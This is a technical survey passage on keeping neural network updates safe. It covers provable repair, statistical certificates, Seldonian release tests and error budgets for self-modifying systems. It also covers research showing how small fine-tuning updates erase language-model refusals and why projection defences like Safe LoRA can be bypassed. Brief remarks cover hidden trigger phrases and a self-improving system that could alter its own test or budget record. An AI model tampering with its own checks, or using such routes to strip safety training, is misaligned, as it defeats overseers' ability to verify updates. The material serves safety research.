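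For text, Tao and Thakur edited BERT, a 12-layer language model, which they used to classify sentences as positive or negative. After the edit, all 66 sentences in one test were provably robust to tiny changes in the numbers that represent them, up from 60. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 83.5%. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) edits the larger language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but it constrains their gradients, which people use to explain predictions, and this does not determine what the models write.

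### Protecting old behaviour with more constraints

A developer can include protected behaviour as constraints in the same optimisation problem as the repair. In a second competition test, Tao and Thakur required each edited network to satisfy all its properties, including those it met before the edit. PREPARED succeeded on 62 of 66 networks.

In *WARP*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show what happens without such protection. They repaired DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on 108 sentences altered to mislead it about their sentiment. The table shows its accuracy on new misleading sentences and on ordinary reviews, all of which it had classified correctly before the repair.

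| Protected examples | Ordinary reviews | New misleading sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 79.5% |
| 50 | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| 200 | 79.8% | 72.0% |
| 800 | 91.4% | 69.0% |
| 2,400 | 95.8% | 64.3% |

With no protected examples, the smallest repair reversed almost every answer. Protecting more examples preserved more of the old behaviour but made the repair less effective against new attacks. Even with 2,400 protected examples, the repaired model got 4.2% of the other reviews wrong.

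Hsu and colleagues edit the layer before the classifier, where the effect of a change is only approximately linear, so their method solves the program repeatedly until the real network classifies every repaired sentence with the required margin. It does not apply this stopping test to protected examples. In the sentiment tests on BERT and DistilBERT, 16 of 1,600 protected examples fell below their required margin, though all were still classified correctly. The method also fine-tunes the model briefly before the repair and protects the answers the model gives afterwards, so it does not protect any behaviour lost during fine-tuning.

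The program can have no solution if the update is too constrained. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, repairing BERT was infeasible with a rank-one update but feasible with a rank-two update.

A certified box protects a property beyond a list of examples. Its limits on each weight are linear, so a developer could add them to a program that repairs an ordinary network. Any solution would then fix the fault and keep the property proved for the box. But if the box is narrow, there may be no solution.

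### Knowledge editing has no such proof

ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for changing facts in a language model, estimates which parts of the model produce an answer and then alters those parts. Its successor, MEMIT, does this for thousands of facts at once. Like provable repair, both make targeted weight changes to correct specific answers, but neither proves what the edited model will do. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (2025) notes that repairs based on locating faulty units can leave the specification violated.

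The missing proof matters little for a single prompt, because the developer can run the edited model and read the answer. It matters more for paraphrases of that prompt and for all the facts that should stay the same, where the evidence comes from experiments. For example, *Model Editing for Vision Transformers* (Huang et al., 2025) adds a step to keep predictions on unrelated images stable and supports it with benchmark comparisons with earlier methods. Averaged benchmark results like these can hide spillover, as can the usual scores for edited language models.

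Provable methods cannot simply take over this task, because the paraphrases of a question do not form a box or a polytope.

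## Guarantees that allow a stated chance of error

A developer who cannot describe all the relevant inputs exactly can still test the model on a sample of them. The developer can then use statistics to calculate a limit on how badly the model can do on other inputs from the same source. This guarantee is weaker than a proof for every input, because there is a small chance that the sample is misleading.

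### From a sample to a distribution

Suppose a model gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of N examples drawn independently from a distribution, and lower scores are better. Let μ be the true average score and m the average on the sample. The risk is that m is well below μ by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that m is at least t below μ:

1. For any positive s, this chance is at most the expected value of exp(sN(μ − m)) divided by exp(sNt). This is Markov's inequality.
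2. Because the examples are independent, the expected value is a product of N factors, one per example. For scores between 0 and 1, each factor is at most exp(s²/8).
3. The chance is therefore at most exp(Ns²/8 − sNt). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2Nt²).

Setting this equal to the permitted chance of error β gives the margin that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use for certified weight regions:

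t = √(ln(1/β) / 2N).

With 10,000 examples and β = 0.1%, the margin is about 0.019. If a model fails on 5% of the sample, the developer can certify that its failure rate is at most 6.9%. The paper also gives a margin based on Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance. For scores between 0 and 1, the variance is at most 1/4, so this margin would be 0.158 for the same sample size and β.

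The 0.1% means that if the developer repeated the test with fresh samples, at most about one test in 1,000 would give a false certificate. It does not mean that each answer has a 99.9% chance of being correct.

Hoeffding's margin is too wide for rare failures. Shrinking it to 1 in 10,000 would take about 345 million examples. A sample with no failures gives a much tighter bound. If the true failure rate is at least ε, the chance that N independent examples all pass is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1 in 10,000, this chance falls to 0.1% at about 69,000 examples. If one example in the sample fails, certifying the same bound with the same confidence takes about 92,000 examples.

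### One test for a whole region of weights

A certified box contains infinitely many networks, and whoever fine-tunes the model picks one of them later. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state their correction for the average score of a single updated model. The correction is valid only if that model's weights do not depend on the sample. An adversary who knew the sample could look for weights in the box that do well on those examples and badly on others.

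The remedy is to give each example the worst score that any network in the box T could get on it:

ψ(x, y) = the highest value of φ(θ′, x, y) for any θ′ in T.

If T is fixed before the sample is drawn, ψ is a fixed score between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to its average. No network in T can have a higher true average than ψ, so one test covers every network in the box, however large it is. Interval bounds give an upper limit on ψ for each example, and the certificate averages these limits. The paper's calculation therefore meets this requirement, although its formula for the margin does not show it.

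Taking the worst case separately for each example is stricter than necessary. The highest sample average of any single network in T would also suffice, though it is harder to compute. It suffices because the network with the highest true average is fixed before the sample is drawn.

The other requirement, that the box be fixed before the sample is drawn, is harder for the procedure to meet. The text calls for examples held out from training, but the printed algorithm trains the first network on a dataset D₁ and then computes the box from the same D₁. Even held-out examples would not be enough if the search for the box used them, because the search widens the box until those examples are close to failing.

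An artificial case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, all starting at zero. Each example has an independent random threshold for each weight, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the network fails on that example if any weight exceeds its threshold. The search uses 9,999 examples and raises each weight's limit to the lowest threshold among them, which is 1/10,000 on average. Every network in the resulting box handles all 9,999 examples correctly. But with every weight at its limit, a new example passes with a probability of only 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the true failure rate is about 63%.

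Weights in real networks do not act independently like this, so the actual error in the published certificates could be far smaller. Their interval bounds remain valid for the examples used, but the procedure as printed does not justify using Hoeffding's margin to extend those bounds to the distribution.

The developer could fix this without retraining by freezing the box, drawing a fresh sample, computing the interval bounds on it and adding the margin. In the digit experiments the method saves ten boxes and may use any of them later, so all ten certificates must hold at once. Giving each certificate a tenth of the permitted chance of error raises the margin only from 0.019 to 0.021. Small stores of old data are a bigger problem. The version of the method that reuses old examples computes each new box from 200 per task, and a fresh sample of that size would need a margin of 0.13.

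### Releasing an update only if it passes a test

A developer can also test each finished model. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed building such a test into the learning algorithm. They called these algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure g of undesirable behaviour, which is positive when the behaviour is unacceptable, and a permitted chance of error β. An algorithm a that learns from random data D must satisfy

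Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − β.

The usual algorithm splits the data in two. It trains a candidate model on one part and uses the other to compute an upper limit on g that holds with probability 1 − β. The algorithm returns the candidate if this limit is at most zero, and "no solution found" otherwise. In fine-tuning, "no solution found" would mean keeping the old model, which is safe only if the old model meets the specification.

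In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. An ordinary algorithm often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm proposed no such treatments in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data.

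The guarantee limits how often the algorithm releases an unsafe model, but not the share of released models that are unsafe. Suppose training produces 1,000 candidates, all unsafe, and each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe model. About 50 could pass, and every released model would be unsafe.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) contrasts Seldonian tests with conformal methods, which typically limit risk on average over the possible samples. An average limit of 1% would allow one sample in ten to produce a model with a 10% risk, if the rest produced models with no risk. Seldonian bounds are more conservative but protect better against such outcomes.

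Many of these tests use Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such reasonable but false assumptions quasi-Seldonian. These algorithms need less data. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the t-test's margin for 10,000 examples and β = 0.1% is about 0.003, and Hoeffding's inequality would need 36 times as many examples to match it. But the t-test can fail badly when harm is rare and severe. A sample that happens to contain no such case has a low average and little variation, so the test gives a margin too small to cover the true average.

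*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies a Seldonian test to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. A second model scores how harmful each response is, and the average score must stay below a limit. Training uses a stricter limit than the test, so that candidates are likely to pass. With β = 10%, the method returned no unsafe model in 30 trials.

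That is weak evidence about the test itself, because all 30 candidates passed. The specification is also loose. Nine responses scoring −2 and one very harmful response scoring 18 would average 0, which meets the limit of 0. The scoring model also learned only which of two responses to the same prompt was more harmful. Adding 5 to all its scores would fit that training data equally well, so the limit of 0 has no fixed meaning.

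### Limiting how far a policy may move

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses one sample of runs to give an advance guarantee for many new control policies. The sample comes from running a safe base policy many times, and it is used to calculate an upper limit ε on how often that policy violates the specification. A new policy may make any action at most α times as likely as the base policy does in the same situation. A program enforces the α limit at every step while the agent runs, so the network's weights can change freely.

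The probability of a particular sequence of events is a product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the outcomes. The environment stays the same, so over T steps the new policy can make any sequence at most αᵀ times as likely. This includes every sequence that violates the specification, so the new violation rate is at most

ε × αᵀ.

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of at most 21 steps each gave ε = 0.009. With α = 1.12, the bound is about 0.1, and the robot reached the goal only 2.1% faster. Near α = 1.25, the bound reaches 1, so it no longer guarantees anything. In tests of the new policies over that range, the upper limit on the violation rate stayed near 0.025. The bound is loose because it assumes that every step of every violating run becomes as likely as the rules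 permit.

Long tasks make this much worse. To keep the bound at 0.1 over 100 steps, α could be at most 1.024. Cloete and colleagues reduced the number of steps by making the robot choose actions a tenth as often and by shortening the time limit after training the base policy. Anisimov and colleagues cite the bound's growth with task length as a weakness of *SPoRt*. Their certificate for grid worlds has no sampling error, because it lists every safety-critical state.

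### An error budget for repeated updates

A 5% chance of error per test adds up over many updates. If a developer independently tests 20 unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%. Reusing the same test data creates another problem, because earlier results can influence which candidates come next.

An error budget limits the total chance of error across all tests. If test k has a permitted chance of error βₖ, the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the βₖ, whether or not the tests are independent. If the number of updates is known, the developer can divide the budget equally among them, as the table does for a total of 0.1%.

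| Updates | Error allowed per test | Margin with 10,000 examples | Examples without failure to certify a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.019 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 0.001% | 0.024 | 115,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.00001% | 0.028 | 161,000 |

Each test needs only slightly more examples, but every test needs a fresh set, so 100 updates at the strict level would use 11.5 million. A certified box avoids most of this testing because one test covers every network in the box. Later updates that stay inside it use up no more of the budget.

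If the number of updates is unknown, test k can receive β/[k(k + 1)]. These shares never add up to more than β, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this schedule for systems that repeatedly modify themselves. The original Gödel machine was a proposed program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test of whether the new version scores higher than the current one.

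The chance of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement provably stays within a set error budget. For this guarantee to hold, the system must freeze each candidate change before drawing its test data, and failed attempts must count against the budget. The system must also be unable to alter the test or the record of the budget.

One of their tests lets the developer check the results at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary test. It works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. The stake might grow by 50% whenever only the new version gets an example right, and shrink by 50% whenever only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the expected stake never exceeds 1, so the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/β is at most β. For β = 0.1%, the stake has to reach 1,000, which takes 18 wins in a row or a longer run of mixed results. The same method can test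 a safety limit if the limit replaces the old version's score.

Wu and colleagues ran the procedure on an image classifier for two rounds. The test accepted the first candidate, which was 11.9 percentage points more accurate on 25,000 randomly drawn test images. The second candidate gained 0.4 points on the images used to select it but showed no gain on the test images, so the system kept the current version.

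The budget also makes the system reject more good updates. In one simulated setting, a test limited to 512 examples detected a modest improvement 29% of the time when allowed a 5% chance of error. When allowed only the share of the budget left for the tenth attempt, it detected the improvement less than 5% of the time.

Comparing each version only with the previous one can also let losses build up. If each update may lose up to one point of accuracy, 20 updates can lose 20 points without failing a test. Wu and colleagues note that Feng, Emerson and Simon studied this problem in medical software and called it "bio-creep". *TAME* (2026) shows that losses can also build up when a system has several objectives, so it compares each version with the original. A specification with a fixed limit also limits the total loss.

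Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that many error budgets eventually stop progress. The argument assumes a gate that judges each update from a fixed set of measurements. Safe and unsafe updates can look alike on those measurements, so a stricter gate also rejects more safe updates. If the permitted error for update n shrinks like 1/nᵖ for any p above 1, such as 1/n², the expected number of safe updates accepted is finite, even if the system runs forever. A budget that shrinks more slowly but still has a finite total, such as one proportional to 1/(n ln² n), can allow an unlimited number of safe updates, though the number accepted still grows far more slowly than the number of attempts.

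In one example, the gate is allowed to accept an average of one unsafe update in a million attempts. If the measurements of safe and unsafe updates differ by one standard deviation, it then accepts at most about 87 safe updates. With a difference of three standard deviations, the limit rises to about 40,000. A sound verifier that accepts half of all safe updates would accept 500,000.

The theorem therefore depends on the gate's evidence never improving. A developer who draws a larger sample for each new test can keep accepting good updates, as Wu and colleagues also note. The sample size needs to grow only slowly, as the table shows. A sound verifier also avoids the limit, because it never accepts an unsafe update and so uses none of the budget.

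### Inputs that no sample covers

All these guarantees assume that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face. If a developer writes 100 prompts and generates 69,000 variants of them, the variants are not independent, so the calculation above does not apply.

The distribution of inputs can also change after the test. Suppose the developer certifies a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and later 1% of inputs are of a kind absent from the sample. If the model fails on all of those, its failure rate is about 1 in 100. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee weakens if users' prompts change. Splitting the allowed chance of error across time periods does not help unless each period has its own valid sample.

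An update can itself change the distribution, for instance when other drivers react to a car's new behaviour. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by running each new policy to collect fresh data and applying the Hoeffding correction again. Before deploying the next policy, it also adds an allowance that grows with the size of the policy change. This requires a known limit on how strongly the surroundings can react.

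An attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail, rather than drawing inputs at random. Even if a model fails on only one input in 10,000, an attacker who finds a failing input can use it every time. A hidden trigger phrase may be so rare that no sample of ordinary text would contain it. Testing on a sample of known attacks bounds the failure rate for attacks of that kind, but not for new ones.

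Combining a sample with region proofs can cover some of these cases. The worst-case score ψ can allow for small changes to the input as well as to the weights, and Hoeffding's inequality still applies to its average. The certificate then bounds how often an attacker could cause a failure by slightly altering an ordinary input, but it does not cover an attacker who writes a completely new input.

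## Why small updates can change unrelated behaviour

Developers need certificates, guards or tests because ordinary fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour. There is some basis for hoping that an update will be too small to matter, or that the developer can steer it around the weights that safety depends on, but neither a small update nor a steered one is guaranteed to leave unrelated behaviour unchanged.

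### How far a small change can spread

Changing a layer's weights from W to W + E changes its output on an input x by Ex, as in the earlier calculation for the last layer. If E stretches vectors by a factor of at most δ, this change is at most δ times as long as x.

Now stack L such layers, each followed by a ReLU and without offsets. Suppose the input has a length of at most 1, no layer originally stretches a vector by more than a factor of s, and fine-tuning changes each layer by at most δ. Let dᵢ be the greatest possible distance between the old and new values after layer i. The rule that ReluDiff uses for differences gives

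dᵢ₊₁ ≤ (s + δ)dᵢ + δsⁱ.

Here sⁱ is the greatest length that the old values can have after layer i. Since d₀ = 0, the bound after all L layers is

(s + δ)ᴸ − sᴸ.

The table shows this bound for δ = 0.01.

| Layers | s = 1 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 52 |
| 20 | 0.22 | 110,000 |

The bound gives an advance guarantee for any specification with a known margin. If the margin is 1, every update that keeps the bound below 1 is safe. But with 20 layers and s = 2, δ can be at most about 0.0000001, which is close to the rounding error on a weight of size 1 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. An update that small may not teach the model anything.

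The true change is usually far below the bound, because the bound assumes that every layer stretches this difference as much as it can. A large upper bound therefore doesn't show that a small update does damage; that requires a lower bound.

### A small update that spills over and a larger one that does not

A linear model with two weights outputs θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ on an input x. A developer wants to raise its output on (1, 0) by 1 without changing its output on (0.8, 0.6). Adding an update (u₁, u₂) to the weights changes the output on (1, 0) by u₁, so u₁ must be 1. The smallest such update is (1, 0), which has length 1, but it also raises the output on (0.8, 0.6) by 0.8.

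The update (1, −4/3) is longer, at 5/3, but it leaves the output on (0.8, 0.6) unchanged, because 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. It does affect other inputs. For example, it lowers the output on (0, 1) by 4/3, while the smaller update doesn't change that output. The better choice depends on which inputs the developer wants to protect.

Gradient descent finds the smaller update because the gradient for the training example (1, 0) is always a multiple of (1, 0), so the second weight never changes. Penalising the size of the update doesn't change the second weight either. If the developer adds the squared length of the update to the squared error, training stops at (0.5, 0), which halves both the shift in the protected output, to 0.4, and what the model learns.

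### The spillover theorem

In *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear models. One case that prompted their work was a language model that learned archaic bird names and then took on a 19th-century persona when answering questions unrelated to birds.

For each input x, let J(x) be the list of rates at which the output changes as each weight changes. In the linear model, J(x) is x. Each step of gradient descent changes the weights by a sum of multiples of J(x) for the fine-tuning examples. The set of all such sums, with J calculated at the starting weights, is the fine-tuning tangent space. In the linear example, it is the line through the origin and (1, 0).

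The tangent-space overlap γ is the lowest rate at which the protected outputs change along any direction in the tangent space. Each rate is a root mean square over the protected inputs. If γ is above zero, every direction that gradient descent can take changes the protected outputs. In the example, (1, 0) is the only available direction, so γ = 0.8. The harmless direction (1, −4/3) lies outside the tangent space.

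Let r be the size of the model's errors on the new examples before fine-tuning, and σ the fastest rate at which moving the weights can change the outputs on those examples. Awasthi and colleagues define the spillover as half the average squared change in the protected outputs, and prove that it is at least

c(γr/σ)²,

where c is a fixed positive number that they do not specify. The proof has four steps:

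1. To remove errors of size r, the weights have to move a distance of at least r/(2σ).
2. Nearly all of this movement lies in the tangent space. The part outside it is at most proportional to r², so it hardly matters when r is small.
3. A movement of length ℓ inside the tangent space changes the protected outputs by about γℓ or more.
4. The model's curvature adds an error to this estimate, but for small r the error is too small to cancel the change.

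In the linear example, r and σ are both 1 and the spillover is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. Halving the desired edit would reduce the spillover to 0.08, but the protected output would still shift by 0.8 times the edit. Keeping the update small therefore reduces spillover but does not prevent it.

### When the theorem applies

The theorem assumes that training uses squared error and small gradient steps, and ends with a perfect fit to the new examples. There must be far fewer examples than weights, and no example's J can be a combination of the others. The initial errors must also be small enough that J hardly changes during training. Language model training usually uses a different measure of error, and often thousands of examples.

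Adding examples enlarges the tangent space, so γ can only stay the same or fall. Suppose the developer adds (0, 1) to the training set and asks for its output to stay the same. The tangent space is now the whole plane, which includes the harmless direction, so γ and the lower bound are both zero. But gradient descent still arrives at (1, 0) and the output on (0.8, 0.6) still shifts by 0.8, so a lower bound of zero does not rule out spillover.

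The theorem also concerns changes in outputs, which need not violate a specification. If the specification allows the output on (0.8, 0.6) to move by up to 1, the shift of 0.8 does not violate it.

Awasthi and colleagues tested their explanation on small artificial problems with two groups of inputs, A and B. Each input consisted of five lists of 80 numbers. The lists in each group lay close to six directions, and the researchers chose how many of these directions the two groups shared. They trained each model on both groups, then fine-tuned it on a few examples from A with changed target answers and measured how much its answers on B changed.

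With 32 fine-tuning examples, the average squared change on B in a linear model rose from 0.0026 when the groups shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all six. In a model with one attention layer, which combines information from different positions, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493.

In another test, both groups had the same average, but the inputs in B were more spread out and therefore lay farther from the fine-tuning examples. The spillover grew with this distance, so fine-tuning does not mainly affect nearby inputs. Penalizing changes from the original weights made the updates much smaller, but spillover remained large when the overlap was high.

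These experiments used 50 steps of Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that the theorem does not cover. The results suggest that the mechanism extends beyond the theorem's conditions, but none of the experiments used language models.

### Steering an update by projection

If the developer knows which outputs to protect, they can keep the protected output in the linear example unchanged by removing the part of the update (1, 0) that lies along (0.8, 0.6). The remaining update, (0.36, −0.48), achieves only 36% of the desired edit. But if the developer continues training and projects every step in the same way, the weights reach (1, −4/3), which achieves all of it.

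In a chat model, nobody has a complete list of the inputs to protect, so developers have to estimate which directions matter for safety. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) estimates them by subtracting the weights of a base model, which only predicts text, from those of the chat model made from it. After ordinary LoRA training, the method compares each layer's update with its projection onto these directions. If the two differ too much, it replaces the update with the projection. This projection keeps the part of the update along the estimated safety directions, whereas the projection in the linear example removed the part along the protected direction.

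The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which initially failed to refuse 3% of harmful requests. The task score in the second row measures a summary's overlap with a reference summary and was 34% before training. In the other rows, it measures general answer quality out of 10 and was 6.31 before training.

| Training data | Not refused, LoRA | Not refused, Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA | Task score, Safe LoRA |
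|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% | 50.7% | 49.8% |
| About 50,000 ordinary instructions | 86.7% | 6.7% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

In the first row, the final model scored almost exactly the same as the original, as one would expect if the method had removed most of the update. The second row is better evidence, because the model kept nearly all of its improvement at summarising. In that test, Safe LoRA changed the updates to only seven layers.

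The projection does not guarantee that safety survives fine-tuning. An update of −V would exactly undo the alignment training, but the projection leaves it unchanged because it lies entirely along the directions in V. A low-rank update can copy the most important part of −V. In practice, Hsu and colleagues use a faster formula, VVᵀ divided by the size of V. This formula also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection, and some of the benefit may come from making the update smaller. They acknowledge that attackers who know the method might get around it.

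Other methods use training data or softer constraints. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) adds a fixed module calculated from safety data and initialises the trainable matrices to suit the task. *CSULoRA* (2026) keeps the part of the update that lies fully in the estimated safe directions and weakens the rest instead of deleting it.

Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) introduced AlignGuard-LoRA in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*. The method penalises movement in sensitive directions. In their two-weight illustration, the penalty is 9Δ₁² + Δ₂², so moving the first weight by 1 adds the same penalty as moving the second by 3. They report up to 50% less loss of safety behaviour. However, they calculate sensitivity from the error on the new task, so the directions they penalise may matter more for that task than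 for safety.

### How a safe start can curve into danger

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can damage safety even if safety depends on only a few directions in weight space, because fine-tuning updates are not random, and an update that starts out in a safe direction can turn towards those few. If safety depends on 100 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update has on average only one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so random updates should hardly need steering away from them.

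After a short training time t, gradient descent with very small steps has moved the weights by approximately

−tg + ½t²Hg,

where g is the gradient of the fine-tuning error at the starting weights and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. Even if g avoids the sensitive directions, Hg may not. Springer and colleagues define an alignment instability condition with three parts:

- **Concentrated sensitivity:** safety depends strongly on a few directions in weight space and very little on the others.
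- **Initial orthogonality:** the first step of fine-tuning has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
- **Curvature coupling:** the second-order term Hg has a substantial component in them.

A model with two weights shows how this works. Let a be a weight that the new task needs to increase, and s a weight that safety depends on. Both start at 0. The fine-tuning error is −a + as, and the loss of safety is 4s². At the start, the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only a. But as soon as a is positive, lowering s reduces the error too. For small t, a is about t and s is about −t²/2, so the loss of safety is about t⁴:

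| Training time t | Safety weight s | Loss of safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.0016 |
| 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.026 |

Each doubling of the training time multiplies the loss by about 16. Springer and colleagues present this fourth-power growth as a general law for early training and as an explanation for failures that seem sudden. Checking the first gradient would not reveal the problem, because s is not yet changing at that point.

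### Where the argument has gaps

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but their theorem describes uncorrected gradient descent. If the developer removed the s component from every step in the example, s would stay at 0 and safety would not suffer. Projecting the finished update once would also return s to 0, even if the path had curved. Springer and colleagues point out that in a real network the sensitive directions can turn as the weights change, so a fixed projection may stop working. They do not prove that projection methods must fail.

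The fourth-power law also needs another assumption. Its proof subtracts an error term that can be as large as a multiple of t³, and for small t this is larger than t⁴. The following example shows that the gap matters. Keep the same fine-tuning error, but let the loss of safety be

4(s + a²/2)².

At the starting weights, all three conditions still hold with the same values. But safety is now perfect everywhere on the curve s = −a²/2, and fine-tuning follows this curve closely. The loss grows only as t⁸/16, so at t = 0.2 it is about 10,000 times smaller than in the table. An appendix to the paper adds a condition that limits how fast the sensitive directions turn, but the proof there still subtracts the t³ term.

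The experiments support parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues measured sensitivity in two small language models using 100 safe responses, and found it concentrated in a few directions. Some concentration was guaranteed, because a measurement from 100 responses can detect at most 100 directions in each part of the network. They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and had another model score the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. The table shows results for four of the datasets.

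| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| School mathematics | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

The paper states that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LLaMA results with LoRA are slightly below the original score. With full fine-tuning, updates that overlapped more with the sensitive directions generally increased harmfulness more, although one dataset was an exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship between overlap and harmfulness. The experiments did not measure curvature coupling or how the loss grew with training time, so they do not test the fourth-power law.

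### Whether safety has directions of its own

Steering updates around safety also requires safety to depend on directions that the new task does not need. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this on five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights. As in Safe LoRA, they subtracted the base model's weights from the aligned model's and ranked the directions in the difference by size. They repeated the tests on models they had trained only on safe responses.

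The researchers first fine-tuned the models separately on mathematics problems and on harmful answers. The two updates lay in the alignment directions to a similar extent. For both updates, keeping only the part in the leading alignment directions had more effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions. This part of the mathematics update improved accuracy more, and this part of the harmful update did more harm. Any change in the leading directions therefore seems to have a large effect.

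They then trained on a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples. In the Qwen model with three billion weights, this raised mathematics accuracy from 61% to 73% and the harmfulness score from 1.47 to 1.99. Projecting out half of the directions, chosen by their rank in the alignment difference, left 4 of the 12 points gained in accuracy and 0.22 of the 0.52 rise in harmfulness. Projecting out random directions instead left 3 points of the accuracy gain and 0.10 of the rise in harmfulness. Choosing directions by their role in alignment separated useful learning from harm no better than choosing them at random.

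A direct comparison of the updates gave a similar result. The harmful fine-tuning update overlapped most with the mathematics update. If safety had its own subspace, harmful fine-tuning and alignment training would probably move the weights in similar directions, even if one undid the other.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports that using LoRA to train a model to refuse puts the safety changes in a low-rank subspace largely orthogonal to what the original model does. This seems to conflict with the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues, but the two are compatible. A developer may be able to add refusals without disturbing a model's other abilities, even if later training for other abilities disturbs the refusals. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested only linear subspaces derived from weight differences and activations, so safety might be easier to separate if it were described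 another way.

### Small updates and the route to refusal

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that alignment mainly teaches a model to connect its existing recognition of harmful requests to refusal, and that fine-tuning breaks this connection while leaving the recognition intact.

In one experiment, researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it complied with none of the harmful requests in their test. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions then raised the compliance rate to 85.7% in a version trained on 256 extra safety examples and to 59.6% in one trained on about 10,000. The first version's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 66% to 52%, though the researchers describe the loss of general ability as mild by comparison.

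Choosing harmless training data did not solve the problem. In one test, training on 100 random instructions raised compliance to 83.0%, and training on the 100 instructions whose gradients least resembled those of harmful examples still raised it to 54.2%. With another selection method and the more heavily trained version, the supposedly safest examples led to 70.6% compliance, compared with 63.4% for random ones. So a good initial direction is not enough, as Springer and colleagues argue, but these results do not show that curvature is the cause.

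LoRA helped most when there was little training data. With LoRA, compliance in the two versions was 24.5% and 11.0% after training on 100 instructions, and 58.8% and 31.2% after training on 5,000. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 instructions gave 74.8% and 67.6%, so LoRA limited the damage but did not prevent it.

Guo and colleagues also measured how sensitive refusals were to weight changes in each layer. Safety training had reduced this sensitivity about 100-fold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 instructions then increased it 11.2-fold in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2-fold for fine-tuning on a science quiz. This suggests that the sensitive directions identified before fine-tuning may not remain the important ones afterwards.

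In another experiment, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This is weaker evidence about where the damage started than it seems, because only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the last layer. Copying that layer's activations would restore most of the behaviour wherever the damage had started.

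The recovery tests are more convincing. After the 100-instruction update, training on ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%. In the more heavily trained version, starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" lowered compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights. The damaged model evidently still had much of what it needed to refuse. This is useful for repair, but it also shows that very little training can switch refusals on or off.

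### Why certified regions still work

Neither theorem contradicts the guarantees for certified regions. Those guarantees restrict where the weights may end up, so they do not depend on the direction of the update or on how far training would move the weights without the restriction.

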